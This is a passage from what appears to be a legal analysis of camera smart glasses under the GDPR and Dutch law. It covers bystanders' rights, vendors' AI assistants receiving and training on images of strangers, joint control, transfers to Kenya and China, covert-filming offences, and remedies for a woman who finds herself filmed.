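Someone who films the same shopping street with a phone also gives passers-by no name, purpose or list of recipients, and Article 13 makes no exception for phones. If the GDPR applies because that person posts the video, they have failed to inform people, just as the wearer has.

IAPP traces the authorities' interest in camera glasses back to 2021, when the Irish and Italian authorities questioned Facebook about the first Ray-Ban model. The Irish authority said that people can generally see a phone or camera, which puts them on notice, whereas the glasses had only a very small light. It had seen no evidence that Facebook had properly tested in the field whether the light alerted people. This argument is about whether people notice the recording, not whether they learn its purpose.

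If camera glasses had a large blinking red light and clicked loudly at the start of every video, people would notice them about as easily as a phone, and could turn away or ask the wearer what he was doing. Any information they still lacked would also be missing if they were filmed with a phone. The AP's objection about what bystanders are told therefore applies to both devices, and only its objection about visibility, which vendors can improve, is specific to glasses.

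IMY, which applies the same rules to both, likewise says the difference is how easy it is to film discreetly. That difference still has some legal weight. Secret filming counts against the wearer in the balancing of interests, and Article 5 requires processing to be fair and transparent, a broader standard than the list in Article 13. Secret filming also makes the intrusion worse. When the AP published its camera rules in 2016, its vice-chair Wilbert Tomesen said the intrusion can be great, especially if people do not know someone is filming them (quoted in Security Management's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens publiceert beleidsregels cameratoezicht*).

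These are good reasons for the AP to worry more about glasses than about phones, but they do not make the phone video lawful. If failing to inform passers-by is enough to prohibit a wearer's street video, it also prohibits most of the street videos people have posted from their phones for years.

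## Who is responsible when footage goes to an AI service

A wearer who asks the glasses' AI assistant about her surroundings may send pictures of strangers to the vendor without thinking of it as sharing. Someone filming with a phone usually knows when the video leaves the phone, because they send or post it themselves. Once the glasses send the pictures, both the wearer and the vendor are handling the strangers' data, and the wearer can be exempt from the GDPR even though the vendor is not.

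### One question at a tram stop

Suppose a wearer at a tram stop in The Hague looks at the timetable and asks the assistant when the next tram to the beach leaves. A woman and a young boy are standing in front of the timetable, and two men are talking behind the wearer.

As with the box of tablets in the pharmacy, the app sends the question and a picture to a server, which sends back the answer that the tram leaves in six minutes. The picture also shows the woman and the boy, and the sound may include part of the men's conversation.

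The vendor may still have a use for the picture after the wearer is done with it. With Meta's glasses, asking about what she sees counts as sharing the picture with Meta AI. According to Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included*, Meta also stores voice recordings that begin with the activation phrase. By default, it keeps them in the cloud for up to a year to help improve its AI. Users cannot opt out and can only delete the recordings by hand. If the microphones picked up the two men when she asked her question, part of their conversation could be stored for up to a year.

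The table shows what can happen to the data of the five people at the stop. Not every vendor takes the last two steps.

| Step | Whose data | Who processes them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the question | The wearer and the two men | The wearer, using the vendor's device | Asking about the tram |
| Taking the picture | The woman and the boy | The wearer, using the vendor's device | Showing the assistant the timetable |
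| Sending both to the server | All five | The wearer and the vendor, through the app | Getting an answer |
| Analysing them | All five | The vendor | Producing the answer |
| Storing them | All five | The vendor | Keeping a history for the wearer, or improving the AI |
| Human review and training | Anyone in the stored material | The vendor and its contractors | Improving the vendor's products |

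The review and the training serve only the vendor, since the wearer didn't need either to catch her tram. The vendor also made most of the decisions about the earlier steps, where the wearer decided only to ask about the timetable. It chose a wide-angle lens and decided whether the app sends the whole picture or crops it to the timetable first.

Three questions matter to the woman and the boy, and each has to be answered separately: whether the wearer is still exempt after sending their picture, what legal role the vendor has, and whether the vendor may keep the picture or train on it.

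### Whether asking the assistant ends the household exemption

Recital 18 of the GDPR suggests that a wearer can use a company's service and remain exempt. Under the recital, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for private processing. This rule would have little purpose if using such a company automatically ended a person's exemption. Someone who keeps an address book in an online account gives the provider all her friends' telephone numbers, but hardly anyone would say this makes her a controller.

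The EDPB takes a similar approach in its October statement. It gives the example of personal translation in a private context, which involves recording what another person says. Every AI function the AP tested worked through an external server, so the board is very unlikely to have meant only glasses that translate without one.

A tram stop is not a "private context", though, and the board did not explain what happens when someone uses the assistant in public. The reasons for exempting a tourist's holiday video mostly apply here too. The woman and the boy are in the picture only because they were standing in front of the timetable, and the wearer may never see it. If the wearer had looked at the woman and asked the assistant to guess the woman's age and where she was from, the woman would be the subject of the recording, and the exemption would be much harder to claim.

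The privacy lawyer Vonne Laan takes a stricter view and rules out sharing recognisable images of others with the manufacturer. EenVandaag paraphrased her position without giving her reasons. She may think an activity is no longer "purely" personal once a company with its own commercial interests receives the images.

That reasoning would also apply to a lot of ordinary behaviour. Many people's phones automatically copy their holiday photos, including those that show strangers, to a cloud service. Anyone who emails a photo to a sister gives a copy to at least one email provider, yet the EDPB considers sharing a photo with a family member exempt. If the exemption ended whenever a company handled a picture, very little digital photography would be exempt.

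Laan's rule is easier to defend if it covers only wearers who know that the vendor trains AI on their images, or who have switched on a setting that allows it. Such a vendor also uses the images for its own purposes, unlike an email provider that only delivers a photo as its customer asked, so the wearer is arguably supplying strangers' pictures to a commercial project. The AP found that users do not learn which companies receive their data, so many wearers could not tell whether this narrower rule applied to them.

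Taken literally, Laan's view would prohibit much of what vendors sell the glasses for. A wearer could ask the AI about a medicine leaflet at her kitchen table, but not about a timetable with people in front of it. If the glasses have no display, she cannot check the picture before the app sends it. A blind wearer cannot check it at all, although the AP considers help for people with poor eyesight a legitimate use. If a vendor could run the same AI model on the phone, asking about the timetable would become lawful, because the picture would no longer reach the vendor. That distinction may make sense, since data protection law is largely about who gets to have the data.

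As far as published accounts show, the AP has not resolved this question. In September it warned about sharing images, but ANP's report, as printed by Dagblad010, does not mention sending them to a vendor. The phrase "use for other purposes", which Quell quoted in English, could cover an upload to an AI service, but it could equally refer to what the wearer does with the images later. In its 2022 answer, the AP applied the GDPR to private recordings that an "unlimited number of people" can see, which does not describe footage sent to one company. In November, the AP explained what its findings on servers meant for buyers and developers, but not what they meant for the wearer's exemption.

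The omission matters because an answer could have strengthened the AP's claim. If every upload ended the exemption, a wearer who uses the assistant in a crowd would nearly always be subject to the GDPR, even if she never posts anything. "Almost always prohibited" would then fairly describe that use, though still not a clip that stays on her phone. But the recital and the EDPB's translation example make it more likely that an upload alone does not end the exemption.

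### Two Facebook cases on joint control

Under the GDPR, a processor handles data on behalf of a controller and follows the controller's instructions. Joint controllers decide together why and how to process the data. The Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly in two cases involving Facebook, both decided under the directive that the GDPR replaced.

In Wirtschaftsakademie (C-210/16, 2018), a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. In 2011, the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein ordered the company to close the page because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The company replied that Facebook was responsible for the cookies.

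The Court held that the company was a joint controller because, by setting up the page, it had given Facebook the opportunity to collect the data, and it could choose criteria for the statistics. It did not need access to the data to be a joint controller. The Court considered the company's responsibility even greater towards visitors without a Facebook account, because visiting the page was enough to start the processing. It also held that merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller.

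In Fashion ID (C-40/17, 2019), an online clothes shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button made every visitor's browser send data to Facebook, even if the visitor did not click it or had never had a Facebook account. A German consumer organisation sued the shop.

The Court divided the processing into stages. The shop was jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, because it had added the button to get more publicity for its products. It was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, since it had no say in that. The shop itself had to inform visitors about the stages it was responsible for. If the two companies relied on legitimate interests, each needed one of its own.

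A shopkeeper who wears camera glasses at work and asks the assistant how many customers are waiting is in much the same position as the clothes shop. Her question sends customers' images to the vendor, and she benefits from the answer. She is probably a joint controller for taking and sending the picture, but not for training the vendor does six months later. She would have to inform her customers. They have no more reason to expect a vendor to receive their images than the clothes shop's visitors had to expect Facebook to receive their data.

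Under Article 26, joint controllers must agree on who does what, and the people concerned can exercise their rights against either of them. In practice, a vendor such as Meta would have to write that agreement into its terms, because a shopkeeper cannot negotiate one with it.

These two cases cannot settle whether the wearer at the tram stop is exempt, because both were about companies, which can never claim the household exemption. If the exemption covers her question, the GDPR does not apply to her, so she cannot be a joint controller. If it does not, her share of the responsibility has to be worked out. She could still argue that she merely used a service, as Facebook's ordinary users do. The vendor would answer that users do not normally send it pictures of people who have never heard of it, and the Court's remark about visitors without an account supports the vendor on that point.

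A vendor that simply stores the wearer's videos may be a processor, which only carries out her requests. For the assistant, the EDPB says the vendor may be a controller, "notably" when it answers a question by analysing an image in which other people appear. If the vendor were only a processor for an exempt wearer, nobody would have to inform the woman and the boy or have a legal basis for analysing their picture. Treating the vendor as a controller gives it both duties. Under Article 28(10), a processor also becomes a controller when it starts deciding for itself what the data is used for. A vendor that chooses to train its own AI on the footage is therefore a controller for the training, whatever its role in answering the question and even if its terms describe it as the wearer's processor.

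### What the EDPB expects of vendors

The EDPB's statement is so far the closest thing to a common European position on camera glasses. It is eight pages long and preliminary, and it is not binding, so a court can disagree with it. Rijo notes that it has less formal standing than the board's guidelines, had no public consultation, and names no manufacturer. But the board consists of the authorities that enforce the GDPR, so a vendor that ignores the statement can roughly predict their reaction.

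The board is worried about more than hidden filming. It says that combining the glasses with facial or voice recognition creates a high risk to people's rights in public spaces. It also expects people to gradually behave less spontaneously because anyone around them might be recording. Along with hospitals, it lists schools, changing rooms, swimming pools, beaches and workplaces as especially sensitive places for the glasses.

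The Dutch Data Protection Authority's main message to vendors is that they have duties of their own. The producer of the glasses, the app provider and the AI service provider can be different companies, and each can be a controller, alone or jointly, depending on who makes the decisions about the data. If a Dutch optician sells glasses with a Chinese app and an American AI model, the optician may have nothing to do with the data, while the app provider and the AI provider may both be controllers.

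A vendor may not rely on the wearer to inform bystanders. SmarterArticles quotes the board's view that privacy notices also "do not seem sufficient or appropriate" for people who do not use the glasses, because the vendor has no relationship with a stranger on the street and cannot contact them. The board therefore strongly emphasizes signals from the glasses themselves.

Vendors may argue that the more lenient Article 14 should apply to them, because they receive the pictures from the wearer rather than from the people in them. In its judgment on Stockholm's ticket inspectors, the Court rejected this argument from a company whose own staff carried the cameras. A vendor is further removed from the people filmed, since the wearer decides when to record, but the vendor designed the camera and its server requests the picture. The Court has not decided whether Article 14 covers vendors, but its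 concern about hidden surveillance would apply just as much to a company that never has to tell people it received their image.

With the statement, the board published a sociological study it had commissioned at the French authority's suggestion. For the study, *The connected gaze*, Bruna (2026) interviewed 22 people, 7 of whom used the glasses, between March and August 2026. He recruited most of the users through social media groups about connected glasses, so they were probably more enthusiastic and better informed than the average buyer. The views in the study are his own, not the board's official position.

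Bruna found that people vary greatly in how well they understand and operate the glasses. Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common this is, but the finding supports the board's warning to vendors. It makes little sense to rely on wearers to explain the glasses to strangers if some hardly understand what the glasses do. One interviewee, a former podiatrist, pointed out how useful AI descriptions of what is in front of them are for people with visual disabilities. For these users, sending pictures to the AI service is the reason to own the glasses, so a rule that simply banned uploading would hurt them most.

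### Keeping the footage and training AI on it

A vendor that is a controller needs a legal basis for each thing it does with the footage. Its contract with the wearer does not provide one, because the person filmed is not a party to it. Consent is no more practical for the vendor than for the wearer. According to SmarterArticles, the EDPB says the vendor would have difficulty obtaining valid consent from people it has no relationship with, and that consent given after the recording does not count.

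The vendor can probably rely on legitimate interests to answer the wearer's question. She wants to know when her tram leaves and the vendor wants to provide the service, both of which are lawful interests. The vendor should send no more of the picture than it needs. If software on the phone can find the timetable and blur everything else, it is hard to argue that the server needs the boy's face. The balance favours the vendor if it deletes the picture as soon as it has answered, because the strangers then lose very little.

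Storing the data weakens the vendor's case. The vendor may keep a history so the wearer can look up an earlier answer, but that requires the text of the answer more than the faces. Meta keeps voice recordings for up to a year by default, which is very long for a question about a tram. It says it does this to improve its AI, a use that the men talking behind the wearer had no reason to expect.

Using the footage to train AI is even harder to justify. The EDPB considered that the balancing test for legitimate interests would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training and for commercial purposes beyond the service the wearer asked for, though it did not rule out that legal basis. This was mainly because bystanders do not expect such uses, especially if they do not know they were recorded. Hamburg's authority had reached much the same conclusion about Meta a month earlier.

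The vendor would also have to show that training is compatible with its original purpose for collecting the picture. Under Article 6(4), compatibility depends partly on the link between the two purposes, the relationship between the controller and the people concerned, and the possible consequences for them. Reading a timetable has little to do with training a general AI model, and the woman and the boy have no relationship with the vendor.

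Vendors can reasonably argue that training on pictures of real tram stops makes an assistant better at reading timetables, which helps blind users in particular, and that one boy's face makes almost no difference to a model trained on millions of images. But if so, the vendor could blur his face before training, and would therefore have trouble showing that using it was necessary.

In May 2025, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in summary proceedings to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis, partly because Meta had announced its plans and let users object. Those users had also chosen to make their posts public. A bystander filmed at a tram stop has received no such announcement and has not posted anything.

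If the wearer asks her question in a pharmacy or a mosque, the vendor may also need one of the exceptions in Article 9.

If a vendor claims that its trained model no longer contains personal data, authorities must judge that claim case by case, according to Opinion 28/2024, which the EDPB (2025) has also published in Dutch. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract those data from it or obtain them through questions, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use. Even if a model passes that test, the vendor needed a legal basis for processing the pictures to train it.

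Bystanders will rarely be able to prove that a company used their image. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, said it is "really difficult to prove" that a company used someone's data for AI training (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). The GDPR partly compensates by requiring the controller to show that it complies. Dutch groups including the Consumentenbond brought a case before an Amsterdam court on 26 November, asking, among other things, for an order barring Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expected a ruling by 24 December.

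### The reviewers in Kenya

In early 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into what happens to footage from Meta's glasses. According to Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses*, Swedish media reported that subcontractors working for Meta in Kenya had viewed highly sensitive recordings to annotate them for AI training. The recordings reportedly showed people in the bathroom, banking details and intimate moments.

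Annotating means labelling what an image shows so that a model can learn from the labels, for example by drawing a box around a cup and typing "cup". A person has to look at the image, which many users may not expect when they talk to an AI assistant. The investigation does not establish what proportion of recordings reaches a human reviewer. Meta says contractors may examine what people share with Meta AI, which suggests that videos kept on a phone are not affected. But few people would knowingly share footage of a bathroom visit with a company, so some wearers either did not realise that the camera was on or did not understand what counted as sharing.

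If the subcontractors only followed Meta's instructions, they were processors and Meta remained responsible for the review. Article 28 would require a contract with them and guarantees that they handle the images securely. None of this gives Meta a legal basis for letting them see the images. A wearer who has accepted Meta's terms cannot accept them on behalf of a partner who walks through the bedroom while the camera is running.

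The investigation also led to a case in the United States. GDPRLocal's *Smart Glasses and GDPR* reports that the law firm Clarkson filed a class action against Meta and Luxottica of America in California in March 2026. The complaint alleges that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy" while sending recorded video to contractors for review and AI training. The case concerns what the companies promised their customers, so a victory would not necessarily help the bystanders in the videos.

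The argument about expectations is more useful to a European bystander. When a stranger sends a picture to an AI service with a question, someone in the background might accept that a computer briefly analyses the picture. They have much less reason to expect that a person on another continent will look at it and label it. This counts against the vendor in the balancing of interests, even if the picture shows nothing embarrassing.

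### When pictures leave the EU

The GDPR has separate rules for sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). A company may do so freely if the European Commission has decided that the receiving country protects data adequately. Otherwise it usually needs standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the Commission in which the recipient promises to follow European rules. The company must also check whether the receiving country's law allows the recipient to keep that promise. Meeting these transfer rules does not replace the need for a legal basis, so a vendor that may not train on a picture within the EEA may not send it elsewhere to train on it.

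The EDPB's guidelines on transfers treat remote access from another country as a transfer, even when the server is in the EU. If Meta stores a picture in Sweden and a contractor in Kenya opens it, the picture has left the EU for legal purposes. Kenya had no adequacy decision when the Swedish newspapers published their investigation, so Meta would have needed contractual clauses or another safeguard.

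Ireland's data protection authority applied this reasoning to TikTok in May 2025. It fined the company €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data were protected there to European standards. TikTok had also told the authority that it did not store such data on servers in China, but later found that it had stored some. The company appealed. The AP found that a pair of glasses sent data to China although the privacy statement named Singapore, which raises similar problems on a much smaller scale.

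These rules have a gap that could affect the cheaper models. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer requires a controller or processor that sends the data, and an exempt wearer is neither. If her phone sends the picture straight to a company in China that has no office in the EU, it is doubtful that this counts as a "transfer". The rest of the GDPR can still apply to a company that offers its service to people in the EU, but a Dutch authority would struggle to enforce it in China.

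The AP rejected a related argument in 2024, when it fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. Uber argued, among other things, that there was no transfer because drivers entered their data directly into the American company's app. The AP disagreed because Uber's Dutch company shared responsibility for the data. A large vendor with a European subsidiary would therefore have difficulty using the gap. A little-known brand that sells its glasses online from outside Europe might succeed, and bystanders filmed with its glasses would then have less protection than those filmed with a well-known company's.

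Security Management reports that the AP raised the problem of foreign servers in its advice on video doorbells, pointing out that countries outside Europe do not always protect personal data equally well. The AP also called on manufacturers to provide, as standard, good privacy settings that private owners can use easily. For glasses, a good default would be to send nothing until the wearer asks a question and to delete the picture after the answer. This would help bystanders more than a setting that wearers have to find for themselves.

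### The proposed change to the GDPR

The rules on AI training may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One aim was to state explicitly that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for training, testing and validating AI models, according to IoT M2M Council's *EU EDPB tightens IoT data collection clause*. The Commission's text covered both developing and operating AI, so it could apply both to answering the wearer's question and to training on her picture.

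The proposal kept the balancing test, so a company could not rely on its interest in AI if the interests of the people concerned outweighed it, particularly if they were children. The Commission also added safeguards, including more transparency and an unconditional right for people to object to the use of their data.

The Council, which represents member state governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to Soares, its text recognises legitimate interests as a basis for AI training but replaces the unconditional right to object with a reference to the existing right in Article 21. Under that article, people must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh theirs. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at NOYB, told Soares that this would reduce people's control over their data and let companies continue training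 "without obstacles".

The Council's position is not yet law. The Council and the European Parliament must agree on the same text and formally adopt it, and the outcome may differ from what either has proposed. Until then, the current GDPR applies.

Even if the Council's version becomes law, it would change less for camera glasses than the debate suggests. Under the Court's judgment in the Dutch tennis case, a commercial interest can already be legitimate. The amendment would confirm this for AI and make it harder for an authority to reject training at the first step. The necessity and balancing tests would remain, and the EDPB's doubts about bystanders concern balancing, so Sardeli's "without obstacles" is too strong. The IoT M2M Council reports that the EDPB gives innovation and product optimisation very little weight unless they match what users reasonably expect. NOYB has argued for a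 stricter rule requiring explicit consent, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

The right to object would matter mostly to the few bystanders who find out what happened. An unconditional right would be better for a woman who finds a video of herself online and suspects that the vendor also trained on it, because she would not have to explain why she objects. Neither version would help the woman at the tram stop, because she does not know that the picture exists and the vendor does not know who she is.

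The part of the amendment on AI training would change almost nothing in the AP's argument about wearers. It would not widen the household exemption, give a private person a new reason to film strangers or excuse her from informing them. It could affect only the premise that a legal basis is needed, and there it would mainly help the vendor. Even if a vendor obtained a secure legal basis for training on bystanders' images, a wearer who posted a video of the same people without a legal basis of her own would still be breaking the law.

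## What the prohibition means for wearers and for people who are filmed

A wearer who posts a video of strangers without a legal basis breaks the GDPR but usually commits no crime. When the AP calls filming "prohibited", it means that filming breaches the GDPR, which is enforced by the AP, not the police. Dutch criminal law has separate offences for covert filming, but they cover much less than the AP's warning. The owner of a building can also ban the glasses in the house rules, even if the camera stays off. The table shows how these rules can lead to different answers.

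| Example | GDPR | Criminal law | House rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming a market square for a private album | Probably exempt | Probably no offence | None on a public square |
| Posting that clip on a public account | Usually a breach | Usually no offence | None on a public square |
| Secretly filming a host in her living room | Possibly exempt | Offence | The host can tell the wearer to leave |
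| Wearing the glasses, switched off, in a concert hall that bans them | Does not apply | No offence unless the wearer refuses to leave | Breach |

### What the AP can impose on a wearer

A wearer who falls under the GDPR has duties that legislators wrote mainly with organisations in mind. The people she filmed can ask for a copy of the footage, object to her use of it or ask her to delete it, and she normally has a month to respond. She must keep the footage secure and delete it when she no longer needs it. If she leaves the glasses on a train with a video of strangers stored on them, she may have to report a data breach to the AP within 72 hours, a duty very few private people will know about. The same could apply if someone uses one of the security flaws the AP found to download her recordings.

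In a 2020 answer to the Tweede Kamer about cameras in a Jumbo supermarket, a minister said the AP can respond to a breach with, for example, a warning letter, an order with a penalty for not complying, or a fine, depending on how serious the breach is. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the AP can also order a controller to delete footage.

The AP can fine a wearer up to €20 million for filming without a legal basis, but any fine has to be proportionate. Recital 148 allows a reprimand instead if the breach is minor or a fine would be too heavy a burden for a private person. Two Austrian fines are a much better guide than the maximum to what a wearer might pay. Austria's authority fined a driver €300 in 2018 for using a dashcam, and a football coach €11,000 in 2019 for secretly filming players in the shower.

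The AP doesn't have to punish every breach either. The Court of Justice held in 2024 (C-768/21) that an authority may take no further measures if none are necessary, for instance because the controller has already remedied the breach. The AP will probably take no further action against a wearer who takes a video down as soon as someone complains.

The published accounts of the AP's two statements mention no fine, order or reprimand against a private wearer of camera glasses. The AP does not publish everything it does. A warning letter might never become public, but a first fine would have attracted a lot of attention this autumn, so the AP probably hasn't issued one.

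### Whether covert filming is a crime

The Dutch Criminal Code has separate articles on covert filming in places that are open to the public and places that are not. Article 139f covers places that are not, including homes. The wording published in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 2003) makes it an offence to deliberately and unlawfully make an image of someone there with a device whose presence the user has not clearly made known.

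This offence covers filming with camera glasses. A man who secretly uses them to film a guest in his bathroom commits it even if he never shows anyone the video. He might argue that the recording light made the camera's presence clear, but that is a weak defence if the light was hard to see, and no defence if he covered it.

Article 441b covers places open to the public, such as streets, shops and beaches, and violating it is only a minor offence. It also applies only if the device was *aangebracht*, or installed, to make images. PILP (2015), a Dutch human rights litigation project, examined the article for an activist who wanted to know whether people may film the police. It concluded that filming in public is in principle allowed, because the article covers only installed cameras.

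The camera in a pair of glasses is arguably installed, since the manufacturer built it into the frame. The purpose of the law supports this reading, because the government told the Tweede Kamer in its explanatory memorandum that it wanted to criminalise camera surveillance that people cannot notice. Until then, the offence for public places had applied only to shops, restaurants and cafés.

The wording is a stronger argument against it. Article 139f refers to a technical device, whereas Article 441b requires an installed one. *Amendement van het lid Van Heemst* (Van Heemst, 2002) proposed extending Article 441b to all places open to the public but did not change the article's description of the device. If being built into a device were enough, phone cameras would also count as installed, and the word would exclude almost nothing. Criminal courts also have to be careful about extending an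 offence beyond its text.

Article 441b therefore probably does not cover a worn camera. It can apply to a man who hides a camera in a beach hut to film sunbathers, but probably not to one who films them with camera glasses as he walks past. Most of the street filming that the AP calls prohibited is not a matter for the police.

Other offences cover some of the worst cases. Since 2024, it has been a crime under Article 254ba to make or publish sexual images of someone without permission, wherever that person is. Posting a video of a woman along with her address to frighten her can be doxing under Article 285d. Secretly recording other people's conversations can be an offence under Article 139b, but only if the wearer intended to record them. The wearer at the tram stop picked up the two men behind her by accident, so Article 139b does not cover her recording.

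### The right to oppose publication of a portrait

The portrait right in the Dutch Copyright Act covers publication, not filming. Under Article 21, someone who did not commission a picture of herself can oppose its publication if she has a reasonable interest in doing so. Courts usually weigh her privacy against the publisher's freedom of expression. She would probably lose if she only walked through the background of a video about Utrecht's shops, but she would have a good case against a close-up video that a man filmed while trying to flirt with her.

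The portrait right applies whether or not the GDPR does, so she can rely on it without first establishing whether the household exemption covers the video. It does not help her if the man just keeps the video on his phone.

### Bans in house rules

The AP's September advice on house rules covered only the use of the glasses. In November, according to Leudal.nieuws.nl, it told owners and managers of sites to ban wearing them as well. With a ban on wearing, staff only have to recognise the glasses, which can still be difficult, rather than catch someone filming when they may not be able to see the recording light.

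Bits of Freedom reports that many organisations, including music venues and saunas, already ban the glasses. An owner can generally set conditions for entry, so these organisations do not need to work out whether a visitor's recording falls under the household exemption. A visitor who stays after staff tell him to leave may be trespassing, which is a criminal offence. But staff cannot simply take his glasses or search his phone for the video.

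A ban on wearing the glasses causes problems for people who need the prescription lenses in them and have no other pair at hand. A hospital can hardly send such a patient away. Dutch equal treatment law requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for people with disabilities, so a blind visitor may be entitled to an exception. A concert hall, for example, could let her use the glasses' AI assistant to find her seat but not let her record the concert.

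In August, the Christian Democrat MPs Zwinkels and Straatman asked the government whether event organisers, bars, schools, care institutions and swimming pools have enough legal means to keep the glasses out (*Vragen van de leden Zwinkels en Straatman*, 2026). They also asked for national guidelines. EenVandaag reported on 23 September that the justice minister had not yet answered questions the party had submitted that month.

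A public street has no house rules, and a municipality would have trouble setting its own rules on filming there. Pels Rijcken en Highberg's *Advisering aan de VNG inzake de gewenste beperking van het gebruik* (2025), a legal opinion for the association of Dutch municipalities, concluded that municipalities cannot regulate doorbell cameras just to protect passers-by's privacy, because only the AP may enforce the GDPR. A municipality would need a different aim, such as public order, and the opinion expresses doubt that filming a street generally disturbs public order.

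The AP seems to have been more optimistic, writing in its 2016 camera rules that a mayor could set requirements for private cameras filming public places. Pels Rijcken and Highberg found this hard to follow without further reasoning. Their opinion was about doorbells, but the objection would apply equally to a by-law banning filming with glasses in a shopping street to protect people's privacy.

### A woman finds a video of herself

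*Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), a note from the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes a BBC investigation published in January, which found that dozens of male influencers on TikTok and Instagram were using Meta's glasses to secretly film women. Suppose a Dutch influencer does this to a woman on the beach at Scheveningen and posts the video, and a friend sends her the link. The household exemption does not apply because he published the video, and he is very unlikely to have a legal basis, which gives her as strong a case as almost any bystander will have.

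The privacy lawyer Vonne Laan told EenVandaag that someone filmed with camera glasses can ask the wearer to delete the video and the manufacturer to remove it. If they refuse, the person filmed can go to the AP or to court, but Laan called these options limited.

The woman starts by messaging the man's account. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, he must delete the video if he had no legal basis for it. Because he made it public, he must also take reasonable steps to tell others who process it that she wants their copies and links removed. He may comply if he is worried about getting into trouble. But a man who secretly films women for an audience may ignore her or make another video about her message. Even if he removes the post, she cannot check whether the original is still on his phone.

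Reporting the video to the platform is often quicker, since the platform can remove it without knowing who filmed it. But anyone who has already downloaded the video can post it again.

A request to the vendor of the glasses is less promising. The woman has to know the brand, which the video may not show. If the man stored the video on his phone and posted it from there, the vendor may never have had a copy. If it has one, it cannot look her up by name, because she has no account. Under Article 11, a controller does not have to collect extra information just to identify someone in its data. She can provide the link, the date and the place, but if those are not enough, the vendor might need to search its footage for her face. She would then have to give the vendor a photo of herself for facial recognition to get her image removed from its systems.

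Deleting the vendor's copy would also leave the post online, unless the vendor runs the platform too. Meta runs Instagram, so a request to Meta could deal with both copies, but it would not remove the video from TikTok if the man posted it there.

### Complaints about doorbell cameras

If these requests fail, the woman can complain to the AP free of charge. The GDPR requires the AP to investigate complaints "to the extent appropriate", which gives it considerable discretion over how much time to spend on each. Doorbell cameras are the best guide to what she can expect, because private people also point them at strangers. Pels Rijcken and Highberg put the number of smart doorbells in the Netherlands at more than 1.2 million.

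*Deurbelcamera's, burenruzie of massasurveillance*, a set of AP slides by Heijungs from March 2026, reports that the AP received 553 complaints in 2025, with 484 filed under neighbours' cameras and 69 under doorbells. Security Management reports 370 complaints and 702 tips about private cameras in 2024. If the AP counted complaints the same way in both years, they rose by about half. The 2025 total is still fewer than one complaint for every 2,000 smart doorbells.

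Even this number seems to be more than the AP can investigate properly. Heijungs explains that a complaint alone usually does not give the AP enough information to judge whether a camera is lawful, and that investigating further takes a relatively large amount of capacity. Many complaints also turn out to be part of escalated quarrels between neighbours. The AP has said that it cannot realistically check every doorbell and that it needs a permanently larger budget to supervise adequately. It plans mostly preventive measures: talking to the police, getting sellers and developers to inform people better, and helping citizens stand up for themselves.

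A Council of State case quoted by Pels Rijcken and Highberg illustrates the work involved when someone asks the AP to act. The request concerned security cameras that filmed part of a public road. AP staff visited the site in April 2018 and used stills to establish what the cameras captured. Only people close to the edge of the property came fully into view. The owners deleted the footage after two weeks, protected the recorder with a password and informed passers-by. The AP found no breach and made some recommendations. The Council upheld this decision in February 2020, nearly two years after the visit.

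The AP could investigate that case because the cameras had an address, known owners and a fixed view. Visiting the beach at Scheveningen would not show the AP what a pair of glasses recorded there last Saturday, and it may not know who wore them. The woman's complaint is easier to investigate in one respect, because the video shows what the man filmed and that he published it. Someone who only suspects that a man on the tram was filming her can give the AP almost nothing to investigate.

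The AP may still decide to make an example of someone. Heijungs lists countering mass surveillance in the private and public domain among the AP's priorities for 2026. A popular channel that shows dozens of secretly filmed women would be a more obvious target than a tourist who filmed a busy square.

### Going to court

The woman can also go to court without waiting for the AP. Pels Rijcken and Highberg point out that Dutch courts already apply the GDPR in disputes between neighbours about doorbell cameras. If the man rejects her request to delete the video, she has six weeks to petition the district court under Article 35 of the UAVG, and she does not need a lawyer to do so. Summary proceedings are faster, but she would normally need a lawyer for them.

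A judge can order the man to remove the video and make him pay for every day he fails to do so. The Gelderland judge who ordered a grandmother to take down photos of her grandchildren set the penalty at €50 a day, up to €1,000. An influencer who earns money from his videos might need a higher penalty. The woman can also claim damages. In 2023, the Court of Justice held (C-300/21) that a claimant must show she suffered harm, but that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

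To sue the man, she needs to know who he is. If his account is anonymous, she may first have to get his details from the platform. In *Lycos v Pessers* (2005), the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that an internet provider can be obliged to hand over a customer's name and address. The content must plausibly be unlawful and harmful, and the person asking must have a real interest in the details and no less intrusive way to get them. That person's interests must also outweigh those of the customer and the provider. The woman might therefore need one court case to learn the man's name and another to get the video removed, and the platform may have only a throwaway email address for him.

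She at least knows that the video exists. EenVandaag points out that people often never discover that someone secretly filmed them and put the images online. Requests, complaints and lawsuits all depend on someone noticing, so they are least effective against people who hide their filming well. A man who covers the recording light and shares his videos in a closed group is unlikely to face any of them, while a tourist who posts a video of a crowded square under her own name is easy to find.

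A small number of complaints about camera glasses would not show that covert filming is rare. Zwinkels and Straatman asked how many reports the police, the public prosecutor and the AP had received, but that figure leaves out people who were filmed without noticing the camera.

### The German lawsuit over what buyers are told

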